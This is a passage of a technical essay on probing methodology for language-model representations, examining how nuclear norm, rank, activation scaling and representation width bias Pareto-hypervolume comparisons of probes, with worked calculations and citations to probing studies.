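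This rule has a weakness when the objective is a nuclear norm. The largest norm on the pooled frontiers will often come from a probe with little or no penalty, and if the training data is separable, that norm depends on when training stopped. For part-of-speech labelling in English, where the uncapped norms extend to about 2,000, the rule would put the cap near 2,200, and the scores of A and B would be close to their best accuracies. Training the unpenalised probes for longer would raise the cap further and change every representation's score. A fixed cap of 400 is arbitrary, but it does not depend on the length of training.

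Two papers on combinatorial problems found the pooled rule unreliable for a different reason: poor algorithms can still get a hypervolume of zero. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) and *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* both sample solutions at random and set the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the sample's frontier. This method seems hard to apply to probes because the norm of a random weight matrix depends on the scale chosen for the random weights.

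Pimentel and colleagues advise reporting the curves alongside the hypervolume, because the hypervolume alone reduces the analysis to a single number again. The curves show whether the cap matters. If one representation's curve is above the other's at every norm, that representation has the larger area at any cap. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the order can depend on the cap, and a researcher should report the cap at which it changes.

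## Why word-identity vectors beat BERT at low nuclear norm

*Pareto Probing* reports that one-hot vectors, which identify only the word, gave the best accuracy in all five languages when probes were limited to a very low nuclear norm. In English, ALBERT was the most accurate with more complex probes, but in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT was not the most accurate on part-of-speech labelling at any norm. Taken at face value, these results would mean that a list of words encodes more grammar than BERT does, a conclusion that Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

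Over the whole range of norms up to the cap, however, BERT has a larger hypervolume than one-hot vectors in every language.

### The explanation from easy tasks

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a word's identity is the most important clue in both labelling tasks. A very simple probe cannot use much else, so it does best with the representation that makes identity easiest to read.

To show how well word identity alone predicts tags and labels, they replaced the probe with a lookup table of each word's most frequent tag in the training data. It labels 72% of words correctly in Marathi and 83% to 87% in the other languages. For dependency-arc labelling, they looked up the pair of linked words, then fell back on one word of the pair, then the other, and finally the most common label. This scores 58% to 68%.

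They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show what BERT adds, and propose full dependency parsing instead. When complexity is measured by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels, BERT's lead over fastText in English grows from 0.04 on part-of-speech labelling to 0.17 on parsing. But in Marathi, BERT trails fastText on both tasks.

Easy tasks probably don't fully explain the one-hot result. One-hot vectors also gave the best parsing results under the tightest norm limits, even though a word's identity predicts poorly which other word it depends on. Perhaps a very simple probe can use little besides identity on any task. But one would also expect this result if the nuclear norm understates the complexity of one-hot probes.

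### The nuclear norm of a lookup table

Pimentel and colleagues do not calculate the norm of a lookup table, but the calculation is short if the inputs are true one-hot vectors. Each word type then has its own column of W. Suppose each column has c in the row for the word's label and 0 elsewhere, so the probe gives the correct label a score of c and every other label 0.

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. Each word has only one label, so each column of W has at most one non-zero entry, and WWᵀ is therefore diagonal. Its entry for a label with n words is nc², so the label contributes a singular value of c√n. The table gives an example with nine words, first with their true labels and then with the labels shuffled.

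| Label | Words, true labels | Words, shuffled labels | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | dog, cat, tree, house | dog, sing, happy, bring | 2c |
| Verb | eat, sing, know, bring | cat, tree, know, house | 2c |
| Adjective | happy | eat | c |

Shuffling the labels only reorders the columns of W, so both versions have rank 3 and nuclear norm 5c. Centring the rows lowers the rank to 2 and the norm to about 3.41c in both versions. Neither measure can therefore be used to distinguish a true table from a random one. Exact one-hot vectors are all perpendicular and equally far apart, so grouping the nouns together is no easier than grouping any other four words.

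This result is exact for the table but only approximate for trained weights. Training under a penalty tends to favour frequent words, which contribute more to the cross-entropy, and it splits the weight for an ambiguous word such as "love" between two labels. Swapping the labels of a common word and a rare one can therefore change the norm. If two unambiguous words are equally common, swapping their labels does not change the norm of the lowest-loss weights, because the swap only reorders the columns in the training problem.

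A large table has a large norm if its predictions are confident. With 10,000 words divided equally among ten labels, each singular value is c√1,000, or 31.6c, and the nuclear norm is 316c. For the correct label to have a probability of 90%, c must be about 4.4, so the norm is about 1,390, more than three times the cap that Pimentel and colleagues used.

### Trained vectors outside the penalty

The "one-hot" vectors in *Pareto Probing* avoid this problem because they are learned rather than truly one-hot. Each word type has a vector e that is trained along with the probe, but the penalty in the paper's equation covers only W.

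Rescaling can therefore lower the penalty. Multiplying every word vector by 100 and dividing W by 100 leaves each product We unchanged, so the predictions and the cross-entropy stay the same, but a nuclear norm of 200 falls to 2. Repeating this rescaling always lowers the total loss further, so the loss has no minimum for any positive λ. Low-norm solutions also exist at any accuracy the trained vectors can support.

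Actual training may not get that far. The gradient for a word vector e is Wᵀ multiplied by the error in the predicted probabilities, so a penalty strong enough to shrink W to zero early on would also stop the word vectors from changing.

The equation suggests that the vectors grew in these experiments, but Pimentel and colleagues do not report their lengths. Probe-Ably's code, which was adapted from the original, also leaves the inputs out of the penalty, but it divides each input by its length before applying W. If the original code also did this division, longer vectors would not help, and training could lower the nuclear norm only by changing the vectors' directions.

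Changing the directions of the word vectors can still lower the norm a great deal. Suppose the 10,000 words all have vectors of length 1, and training gives every word with the same label the same vector, with the ten vectors perpendicular to one another. W then needs one singular value of c for each label, so its nuclear norm is 10c. At 90% confidence this is about 44, compared with 1,390 for one-hot vectors, which also have length 1 and give the same predictions. The word vectors now store the table, which the nuclear norm of W does not count, and they could store a random table with the norm just as low.

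Rank does not measure it either. A rank-1 probe can read a single number z from each word vector and give label k the score 2kz − k², where the bias supplies −k². This score is highest for the k closest to z. Training can therefore store any table from words to labels by setting each word's z to its label's number, although gradient descent may not find this solution.

### Trained and fixed word vectors compared

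The random vectors in *Pareto Probing* are a useful comparison because they also give each word type its own vector, but one that never changes. The table shows their part-of-speech hypervolumes alongside those of the one-hot vectors and the lookup table's accuracy.

| Language | Lookup accuracy | One-hot, norm | Random, norm | One-hot, rank | Random, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
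| English | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Finnish | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Turkish | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

When complexity is measured by nuclear norm, the one-hot score is within 0.03 of the lookup accuracy in every language. A probe that sees only the word can hardly do better than the lookup table, and the hypervolume averages accuracy over all norms up to the cap, so the one-hot probes must reach nearly their maximum accuracy at very low norms. In English, a representation would score 0.85 if its probes reached 86% accuracy at a norm of about 5 and stayed there. The same calculation gives a norm of about 14 for Finnish, though rounding makes both figures rough.

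Such flat curves are consistent with the table being stored outside W, but they do not prove it, because a probe on true one-hot vectors could also stay accurate at a low norm by assigning lower probabilities to its predictions.

The gap between one-hot and random vectors is stronger evidence. In English, one-hot vectors score 0.85 and random vectors score 0.63. Both identify every word in the training data, so word identity alone cannot account for the difference. With fixed random vectors, W has to store the whole table, and it cannot fit every word when there are far more word types than coordinates. Marathi has the smallest gap, 0.08 by norm, and its treebank is tiny, so W has much less to store.

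Most of the advantage seems to come from training the vectors' directions. Their growth cannot be the main cause, because rank ignores scale and the English gap is 0.22 by both rank and nuclear norm. In the other four languages, the gap is 0.04 or 0.05 wider by nuclear norm than by rank, so scale may have a small effect.

Training does not explain everything. Pimentel and colleagues write that untrained random vectors also almost always look better than BERT when probes must be simple. One possible reason is scale. Pimentel and colleagues drew each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, so a random vector with 768 coordinates has a length of about 28, and the vectors for different words have almost no component in common. If BERT's vectors vary less between words, a probe needs larger weights to tell the words apart.

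### Putting activations on a common scale

A probe on larger activations can use proportionally smaller weights to produce the same outputs, so the scale of the activations affects the nuclear norm but not the rank. Scale also changes the effect of the penalty, since training on activations multiplied by a with penalty weight λ is equivalent to training on the original activations with penalty weight λ/a. Nuclear norms from different representations are therefore comparable only after the researcher puts the activations on a common scale, which can be done in several ways.

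Probe-Ably divides each vector by its length, which removes differences in overall scale but also discards any information in the lengths. *Does My Representation Capture X?* gives the equation for the penalty but does not mention this step, so someone who rebuilt the probe from the paper would get norms on a different scale. If most of each vector is a component that all words share, the differences between words are still small after the division, and the probe still needs large weights.

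This is a practical problem in language models, because a few of their coordinates can be enormous. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that these massive activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in a layer. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues cite earlier findings that a hidden representation typically has fewer than ten, always at the same coordinates, and often on the first token, a full stop or a line break. In their own experiments, they also found massive activations in image classifiers that are not transformers.

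Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, massive activations reach about 400. In an example with five randomly chosen tokens, only the first had massive activations.

Suppose one coordinate of the first token is 400 and every other coordinate of all five tokens has size 1. The first vector has a length of about 403 and the others about 45. Dividing each vector by its own length shrinks the first token's ordinary coordinates nearly nine times as much as those of the other tokens. Dividing all five by their root-mean-square length, about 185, preserves the tokens' relative lengths but leaves the other four vectors with a length of only about 0.25. A probe on those four would need weights four times as large as it would if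 the first token were left out.

Comparisons between layers and between models have the same difficulty. Massive activations usually appear in an early layer and fade in the last few, so the overall scale can jump between neighbouring layers even if a feature stays the same. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites evidence that outlier coordinates depend on a model's training, not simply on its size. Two models of equal width may therefore need quite different corrections.

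Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, works well if every example comes from the same token position, because subtracting the mean removes a massive activation that hardly changes between inputs. It works badly when positions are mixed. If a coordinate is 400 on one token in twenty and close to 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 87. Dividing by that shrinks ordinary variation of size 1 to about 0.01, so a probe needs a very large weight to read it.

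Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the affected tokens or by replacing the massive values with their average. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, earlier work found that making this replacement inside a running model barely affects its performance, which suggests that the values carry little information about the particular input. But when Fahradyan and colleagues instead zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia 160M, a small language model, its accuracy fell from 41% to 21%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 41%. A probe works on a copy of the activations, so changing them there does not harm the model.

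### Whitening

Unlike standardising, whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. It subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that every direction has a variance of 1. If a probe on the original activations has weight matrix W, a probe on the whitened activations with weight matrix WΣ^(1/2) and an adjusted bias makes the same predictions.

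The singular values of WΣ^(1/2) are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WΣWᵀ, the covariance matrix of the class scores. The nuclear norm after whitening is therefore the sum of the standard deviations of the scores along their principal directions. Invertible linear changes to the activations don't affect this norm, which removes the problem of units. But two probes that give the same scores now have the same norm, even if their input representations differ. The norm is therefore no lower when a representation stores a feature in a direction with large variance, though this is arguably part of what makes the feature easy to extract.

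Recent work on comparing probes supports taking the covariance into account. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the similarity between the weight vectors of different truth probes to predict how well each probe would work on another kind of data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in performance, and a version weighted by Σ explained 98%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to more models, layers and concepts, and proved it for two balanced classes whose scores follow Gaussian distributions. Both papers compare the directions of probes rather than their norms, but the same reasoning applies. If the activations barely vary along some direction, a weight on it has almost no effect on the scores but still counts in full towards the nuclear norm of W.

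Calculating the norm of WΣ^(1/2) for a finished probe corrects for this safely, but training a penalised probe on whitened activations is riskier. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most of the variance lay in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Whitening scales up the thousands of remaining directions until they vary as much as the main ones, so the probe can use them to memorise labels with no extra penalty.

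A common safeguard is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this when it compares directions in a language model, estimating Σ for each layer from 600 hidden states and adding 0.001. But 600 vectors can vary in at most 599 directions around their mean. If the hidden states have more than 599 dimensions, the remaining directions have an estimated variance of zero, and whitening with this Σ would multiply them by 1/√0.001, or about 32, whatever their true variance. The added constant would then partly determine how large a nuclear norm a probe trained on the whitened activations needs in order to memorise, so researchers should report the constant with the norm.

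## Comparing representations of different width

The probing tool Probe-Ably adopted the nuclear norm penalty of Pimentel and colleagues. The paper that introduced the tool, *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advises researchers to compare representations of the same size as far as possible, because a narrow one may reach its best accuracy at a lower probe complexity and so look better than a wide one. It gives no experiment or calculation to support this. A bias in favour of wide representations is easier to demonstrate, since every extra coordinate gives a linear probe another weight per class with which to memorise training labels.

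### How Probe-Ably compares representations

A researcher gives Probe-Ably each representation's vectors for a set of examples, together with the examples' labels. If the researcher doesn't provide a control task, Probe-Ably creates one by giving every example a random label. It then trains probes with many different penalty weights λ and plots their accuracy and selectivity against their complexity, which for linear probes is the nuclear norm. *Does My Representation Capture X?* advises researchers to distrust high accuracy where selectivity is low, and to put more trust in a difference between representations if it holds across a range of complexities. The paper's example compares layers of BERT-base over 50 probing runs. These layers all have 768 coordinates, so the example doesn't compare representations of different width.

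Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, used Probe-Ably on representations of different widths. They probed BERT and RoBERTa for six abstract categories, such as "biological object" and "cognitive event", using 2,760 examples divided equally among the categories. In one experiment they averaged a layer's vectors over the whole text. In another they concatenated a single word's vectors from four layers. For each representation they trained 50 linear probes and reported the highest selectivity and the accuracy of the probe that reached it.

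| Representation | Width | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, whole text | 768 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, whole text | 1,024 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa-base, whole text | 768 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large, whole text | 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| BERT-base, single word | 3,072 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large, single word | 4,096 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa-base, single word | 3,072 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
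| RoBERTa-large, single word | 4,096 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

In both experiments, the wider BERT model was less accurate than the narrower one, while the wider RoBERTa model was more accurate. Jullien and colleagues knew of the advice about equal sizes, and responded by extending the range of complexities until the wide models had clearly passed their peak in selectivity. This deals with the problem that Probe-Ably's developers describe, because the height of a peak, unlike a Pareto hypervolume, doesn't depend on the norm at which it occurs. But it doesn't correct for the extra weights that a wide representation gives the probe.

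Those weights may have mattered here. Jullien and colleagues give the split as 552 examples for training, 552 for validation and 1,656 for testing. They may have printed it in reverse order, since they fine-tuned the models on 60% of the data, which is 1,656 examples. If the printed order is right, every probe had fewer training examples than coordinates and could have fitted any labels.

Selectivity would probably not have revealed this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the accuracy on random labels, which was between 0.17 and 0.21 in the whole-text experiment, compared with 0.17 for guessing. No probe can predict a random label for a new example, so if Probe-Ably scores the control task on held-out examples, as these figures suggest, the accuracy stays near chance however much the probe has memorised. The single-word probes on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large don't fit this reading,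 because the table shows that they scored 0.30 and 0.44 on the control task.

### Capacity at a fixed rank

A probe of rank r has r(K + d − r) free parameters, so its capacity grows with width even when the rank stays the same. The table shows this for 45 classes and rank 10. It also shows the number of weights in a two-class probe, including the bias, and the number of random labels the probe has an even chance of fitting.

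| Width | Free parameters, 45 classes, rank 10 | Weights, two classes | Random labels, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,350 | 301 | 602 |
| 768 | 8,030 | 769 | 1,538 |
| 4,096 | 41,310 | 4,097 | 8,194 |

The rank-10 probe has twelve times as many free parameters at width 4,096 as at width 300, but a plot of accuracy against rank puts both at the same position on the rank axis.

With two classes, rank doesn't help compare probes, because every working probe has rank 1 after centring. The last column of the table comes from a theorem about how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. Thomas Cover stated and proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), before the 1965 paper of his that writers usually cite as its origin, and he credited several earlier authors with equivalent results.

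Take N points in D dimensions, and suppose they are in general position, which means that every D of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. A boundary through the origin can separate

C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)]

of them. A bias acts like one more coordinate that always equals 1, so for a probe with a bias, D is d + 1.

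For example, four points in a plane, no three on a line, have 16 possible labellings. With a bias, D is 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, no straight line can separate the two labellings in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

The proof adds the points one at a time. Any separable labelling of the first N points remains separable when the new point gets at least one of the two labels. Both labels work if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, D−1) such labellings. Therefore

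C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

and repeated use of this rule gives the formula.

When N is no larger than D, the sum includes every term and C(N, D) equals 2^N, so a two-class probe can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position. For more points, dividing C(N, D) by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting fewer than D heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At N = 2D this chance is exactly one half, so Cover puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random examples per weight.

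The change around that point is abrupt. Suppose a researcher gives 1,200 examples random labels from two classes. The chance that a probe can fit the labels equals the chance that 1,199 fair coin tosses give no more heads than the probe's width. The average number of heads is about 600, with a standard deviation of about 17. A width of 300 is 17 standard deviations below that average, and a width of 768 is nearly ten above it. The narrow probe therefore almost surely cannot fit the labels and the wide one almost surely can, though both have rank 1. The university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the corresponding Gaussian approximation for any number of points and dimensions. Under this approximation, the chance of a perfect fit at width 768 is about 98% with 1,460 labels and below 3% with 1,616.

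Representations are not always in general position. Context-free word vectors violate the condition because every token of "dog" has the same vector, and no probe can give that vector two different labels. Contextual activations are more likely to satisfy it, even if most of their variance lies in a few directions, since the theorem holds however small the remaining variation is. But a probe may need very large weights to exploit that variation, and a penalty or a short training run can then stop it from reaching its full capacity.

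Cover also calculated how often the training labels leave a new point undecided, meaning that some separating boundaries give it one label and some the other. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the undecided fraction approaches d/(N − d) for large N above 2d. With four labels per coordinate, a third of new points are undecided. Bringing this below a tenth takes about 11 labels per coordinate, which is 3,300 labels at width 300 and 45,000 at width 4,096. Real labels usually follow some pattern, so fewer may be enough, but using the same number of labels for a narrow and a wide representation does not make the comparison fair.

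### When logistic regression has a finite solution

Separability also determines whether the nuclear norm of an unpenalised probe is meaningful, because on separable data the weights grow for as long as training continues. Two-class logistic regression has a finite solution only if no linear boundary separates the classes. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives when to expect a finite solution for n examples drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

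Let Y be the label, +1 or −1. Let X be a standard normal variable that measures the example's position along the one direction that affects the label, and Z an independent standard normal variable. As n and d grow together, a finite solution almost surely exists if d/n is below

h = minimum over t₀ and t₁ of the average of (t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²

and almost surely does not exist if d/n is above it. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If the labels are balanced and have nothing to do with the inputs, the expression in brackets is as likely to be positive as negative. The average is then half of t₀² + t₁² + 1, which is smallest when t₀ and t₁ are zero. This gives h = 1/2, in agreement with Cover's two examples per weight.

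The threshold is lower when one class is rare. If the labels are random but 90% of them belong to one class, h is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this on simulated sets of 4,000 examples and always found a finite solution when d/n was below 0.24, and never when it was above 0.28. A probe of width 768 can therefore separate about 3,000 random labels in a 90:10 ratio, compared with about 1,500 balanced ones. The width-300 probe that could not separate 1,200 balanced labels is close to its threshold with 1,200 labels in a 90:10 ratio.

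Labels that depend on the inputs are also easier to separate, and h approaches zero as the dependence gets stronger. A probe for a property that the network represents clearly may therefore have no finite solution even when there are many more examples than coordinates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that the same kind of threshold exists for the wider class of elliptical input distributions and for two-class models besides logistic regression.

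Comparing two widths is awkward when the threshold falls between their values of d/n. With 1,200 balanced random labels, the probe on the narrow representation (d/n = 0.25) settles at a finite norm, while the norm of the probe on the wide one (d/n = 0.64) depends on when training stopped. Rescaling or whitening the activations cannot help, because linearly separable data remain separable after any invertible linear change to the inputs. Candès and Sur accordingly find that the covariance of the inputs does not affect the threshold.

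### How width changes the nuclear norm

A penalty keeps the norm finite, but the norm that a probe needs still depends on width. Neither Pimentel and colleagues nor Probe-Ably's developers calculate how, but a simple case shows the effect. Put m copies of a representation h side by side. The result has md coordinates and contains no new information. If W is a probe on h, then the matrix W′ that consists of m copies of W/m, also side by side, gives the same class scores, because each copy contributes 1/m of every score. Now

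W′W′ᵀ = m × (W/m)(W/m)ᵀ = WWᵀ/m

The singular values of W′ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of this matrix, so each one is a singular value of W divided by √m. Copying therefore divides the nuclear norm by √m and leaves the rank unchanged. The example probe for nouns, verbs and adjectives had singular values 8 and 6. With four copies of its representation, these become 4 and 3, so the nuclear norm falls from 14 to 7.

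No other probe on the copies gives the same scores with a smaller nuclear norm. To match W on every input, the m blocks of a probe must add up to W. Adding them is the same as multiplying the probe by a stack of m identity matrices, whose largest singular value is √m. This multiplication can increase the nuclear norm by at most a factor of √m, so the probe's nuclear norm is at least that of W divided by √m.

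A fixed cap or penalty is therefore looser for the copied representation. With four copies, a cap of 400 allows everything that a cap of 800 would allow on the original, and a given λ has half its usual effect. The squared penalty in ordinary logistic regression also weakens, because with m copies the same predictions require only 1/m of the sum of squared weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a single penalty setting for language models from 512 to 5,120 coordinates wide. If the additional coordinates in the widest model only repeated the others at the same scale, the penalty would be ten times weaker than for a 512-coordinate model.

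Copying a representation also multiplies the length of every vector by √m, and the probe needs smaller weights only because its inputs are longer. Dividing each vector by its length, as Probe-Ably does, cancels this effect exactly, but it creates a different problem if the extra coordinates are irrelevant to the task. For both cases, the table gives the nuclear norm needed for the same predictions, as a multiple of the original norm, when the representation becomes four times as wide and its vectors twice as long.

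| What the extra coordinates contain | Inputs left as they are | Inputs divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| Three more copies of the original | 0.5 | 1 |
| Values unrelated to the task | 1 | 2 |

The probe can give the unrelated coordinates weights of zero, so before the division they add nothing to the norm. The division halves the values of the useful coordinates, which then need weights twice as large. This may explain Probe-Ably's warning. If the tool has scaled its vectors to length 1, a wide representation that uses a small share of its coordinates for the task will reach its best accuracy at a higher norm.

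Width may also have affected the comparison between BERT and fastText in *Pareto Probing*. The usual pretrained fastText vectors have 300 coordinates and BERT's have 768. In Finnish, fastText did better than BERT by nuclear norm but worse by rank. A probe on BERT has more parameters at each rank, which would favour BERT on the rank measure. If the original code scaled its inputs as Probe-Ably does, irrelevant coordinates would put BERT at a disadvantage on the norm measure. *Pareto Probing* did not vary the width, so its results cannot show how much of the reversal is due to width.

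### Bounds that depend on the norm

Some results in learning theory bound overfitting in terms of a classifier's norm, with no explicit dependence on the width d, so they seem to offer a way to compare probes across widths. Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of classifiers can match random labels on the actual inputs. Pimentel and colleagues mention Rademacher complexity but do not apply it to probes.

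For two-class probes, the calculation takes only a few lines. Give each input hᵢ a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, and consider all weight vectors w of length B or less. The best average agreement between the probe's scores and the signs is

maximum over w of (1/n) × Σ εᵢ(w·hᵢ) = (B/n) × the length of Σ εᵢhᵢ

The maximum occurs when w points in the same direction as the sum. Because the signs are independent, the average squared length of the sum is just the total of the inputs' squared lengths. If no input is longer than R, this total is at most nR², so the average agreement is at most

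BR/√n

If there are K classes, each with a separate random sign, and the nuclear norm is at most B, the same argument gives BR√(K/n). The gap between a probe's expected loss on training and test data is at most a constant multiple of such a quantity if the loss doesn't change too fast as the scores change.

The formula no longer contains width explicitly, but R may still depend on it. If each coordinate has a typical size of 1, the length of an input is about √d and the two-class limit becomes B√(d/n). With B = 10 and 1,200 examples, the limit is 5.0 at width 300, 8.0 at width 768 and 18.5 at width 4,096. If every input has length 1, the limit is 0.29 at all three widths. A norm-based bound is therefore independent of width only when input length is held fixed.

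### Experiments that vary the width

Language researchers first noticed these effects when comparing sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector. *ParaNMT-50M* (2017) reports that wider embeddings did better on tasks with a trained classifier, but not on tasks that measure the similarity of two sentences. The paper suggests that the extra weights help the classifier separate the data.

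Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how much width alone affects probing accuracy. Their baseline averages the 300-coordinate pretrained vectors of a sentence's words. The wide version first multiplies each word vector by a random matrix to give it 4,096 coordinates, then combines the words by averaging, adding or taking the maximum of each coordinate. Apart from the pretrained word vectors, only the classifier is trained. The table gives accuracies on some of their probing tasks.

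| Task | Average, width 300 | Random projection, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 |
| The sentence's top-level grammatical structure | 62.7 | 71.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Whether a noun or verb was replaced | 50.5 | 49.5 |

On the first three tasks, a random matrix raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 points, which someone could easily mistake for knowledge of grammar. On the last two, both versions stayed at chance. Neither version encodes word order, so adding coordinates could not reveal a swap.

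The classifier's capacity explains only part of the gain. If the wide version just averages or adds, its 4,096 coordinates are combinations of the same 300 numbers (plus sentence length, when it adds), so a linear classifier can do almost nothing more with them than it could before. Taking the maximum records facts about individual words that an average blurs together, so the wide vector may contain more information about the sentence as well as giving the classifier more weights.

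Wieting and Kiela also varied the width from 512 to 24,576 for three kinds of random encoder. Accuracy mostly rose with width, though on some tasks it eventually fell, apparently because of overfitting. The best random encoder averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder of the same width trained on labelled sentence pairs, across ten tasks.

Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found the same trend by training ordinary word vectors at different widths and averaging them. A pair of more elaborate encoders, with 512 and 700 coordinates, had little or no advantage over averages of the same width. Eger et al. conclude that logistic regression implicitly favours larger embeddings. However, they trained the word vectors separately at each width, so the wider vectors could have captured more information about the words, and the trend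 cannot be attributed entirely to the classifier.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets. The share of datasets on which a probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the number of parameters predicted this share better than any other factor considered. Pythia-14m has only 128 coordinates per vector, while Qwen3-14B has 5,120. Each dataset contains 1,000 pairs of sentences, so a probe on Qwen3-14B has enough weights to fit any labelling of a whole dataset, and a probe on Pythia-14m has far too few. Memorising sentences doesn't help a probe classify new ones, so width probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But larger models are also deeper and better trained, and a comparison across 25 finished models cannot separate these effects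 from the effect of width.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a formula in which the number of labels D and the number of model parameters N affect a probe's progress towards its accuracy ceiling only through D√N. A model with four times as many parameters thus needs half as many labels to make the same progress. The additional coordinates in larger models evidently make the relevant features easier to find, and this outweighs the difficulty of searching through a wider vector. If they only gave the probe more capacity to memorise, larger models should need more labels.

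A larger model does not improve the results of every probe. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts language learners' proficiency from a model's activations. Averaged over all layers and probe types, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better than the one with 8 billion, because the linear regression probe did unusually badly on the larger model. Without that probe, the larger model led by 0.002. The paper does not test whether width was responsible, but linear regression without a penalty is known to overfit badly when there are about as many coordinates as examples.

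### Matching the widths

The most direct remedy is to project every representation to the same number of coordinates before training the probes. The probes then have equal capacity, provided the projection is chosen without using the labels. With 50 coordinates, a two-class probe has an even chance of fitting 102 random labels, regardless of the representation's original width.

Representations are usually reduced to a common width by keeping the principal components with the most variance, which can discard a feature that varies little. *H-Probes* (2026) trained probes for tree structure on the top components of models with up to 14 billion parameters. On the largest reasoning model, the probes kept improving until they had 50 components, but the paper uses ten, partly because removing a larger subspace from the model had less targeted effects. A common width of ten would therefore have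 understated what this model represents, and the size of the understatement might differ between models.

A random projection weakens every feature, although it does not favour directions with high variance. Suppose two classes differ along one direction and the activations vary equally in all the others. Keeping k random directions out of d reduces the squared distance between the classes, relative to the noise, to k/d of its original value on average. Projecting to 300 dimensions therefore keeps an average of 39% of the squared distance for a representation of width 768, but only 7% for one of width 4,096. Projecting both to the same width can thus reverse the original bias and penalise the wider representation.

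Using the labels to choose the directions preserves more. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which looked for signs that a language model's answer is correct, a supervised method called partial least squares beat unsupervised reduction in all 11 models. But partial least squares chooses its directions from the full width, so a wide representation still offers more ways to fit random labels. The paper also tested probes transferred from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B and vice versa through a projection to a common width. The transferred probes did no better than chance, so each representation still needs its own probe.

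Projecting the narrow representation upwards discards nothing, but a linear projection doesn't equalise capacity either. A 300-coordinate representation spread over 4,096 coordinates still occupies only 300 dimensions, and a two-class probe on it can still fit only about 600 random labels. Projecting upwards can also make results worse. When Wieting and Kiela randomly projected the trained encoder SkipThought from 4,800 to 24,576 coordinates, its scores fell on eight of the ten tasks.

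They instead recommend comparing each encoder with a random one of the same width. In classifying questions by type, the 300-coordinate average scored 81.5, the random projection to InferSent's width scored 88.8, and InferSent scored 90.8. InferSent's lead therefore shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.0 when the baseline is as wide as the encoder. This comparison keeps the full representation and requires no assumption about which directions matter.

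A random baseline is an imperfect control because it can match or differ from the trained representation in ways other than width. A baseline that starts from pretrained word vectors already contains a lot of information about words, while one with entirely random weights, like the reset GPT-2, may make words harder to tell apart. The difference from the baseline is also hard to compare across widths when both scores are near 100%, because there is little room for improvement. The baseline corrects only the accuracy, so it provides no common scale for the nuclear norm.

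Putting the activations on a common scale addresses the nuclear norm's dependence on scale, but the choice of scaling matters. Eger and colleagues standardised each coordinate and then divided each vector by its length, which changed the ranking of some encoders even with a trained classifier. They suggest trying each encoder with and without normalisation and keeping whichever works better. That is reasonable for maximising accuracy, but the norms of two representations would be in different units if only one were normalised.

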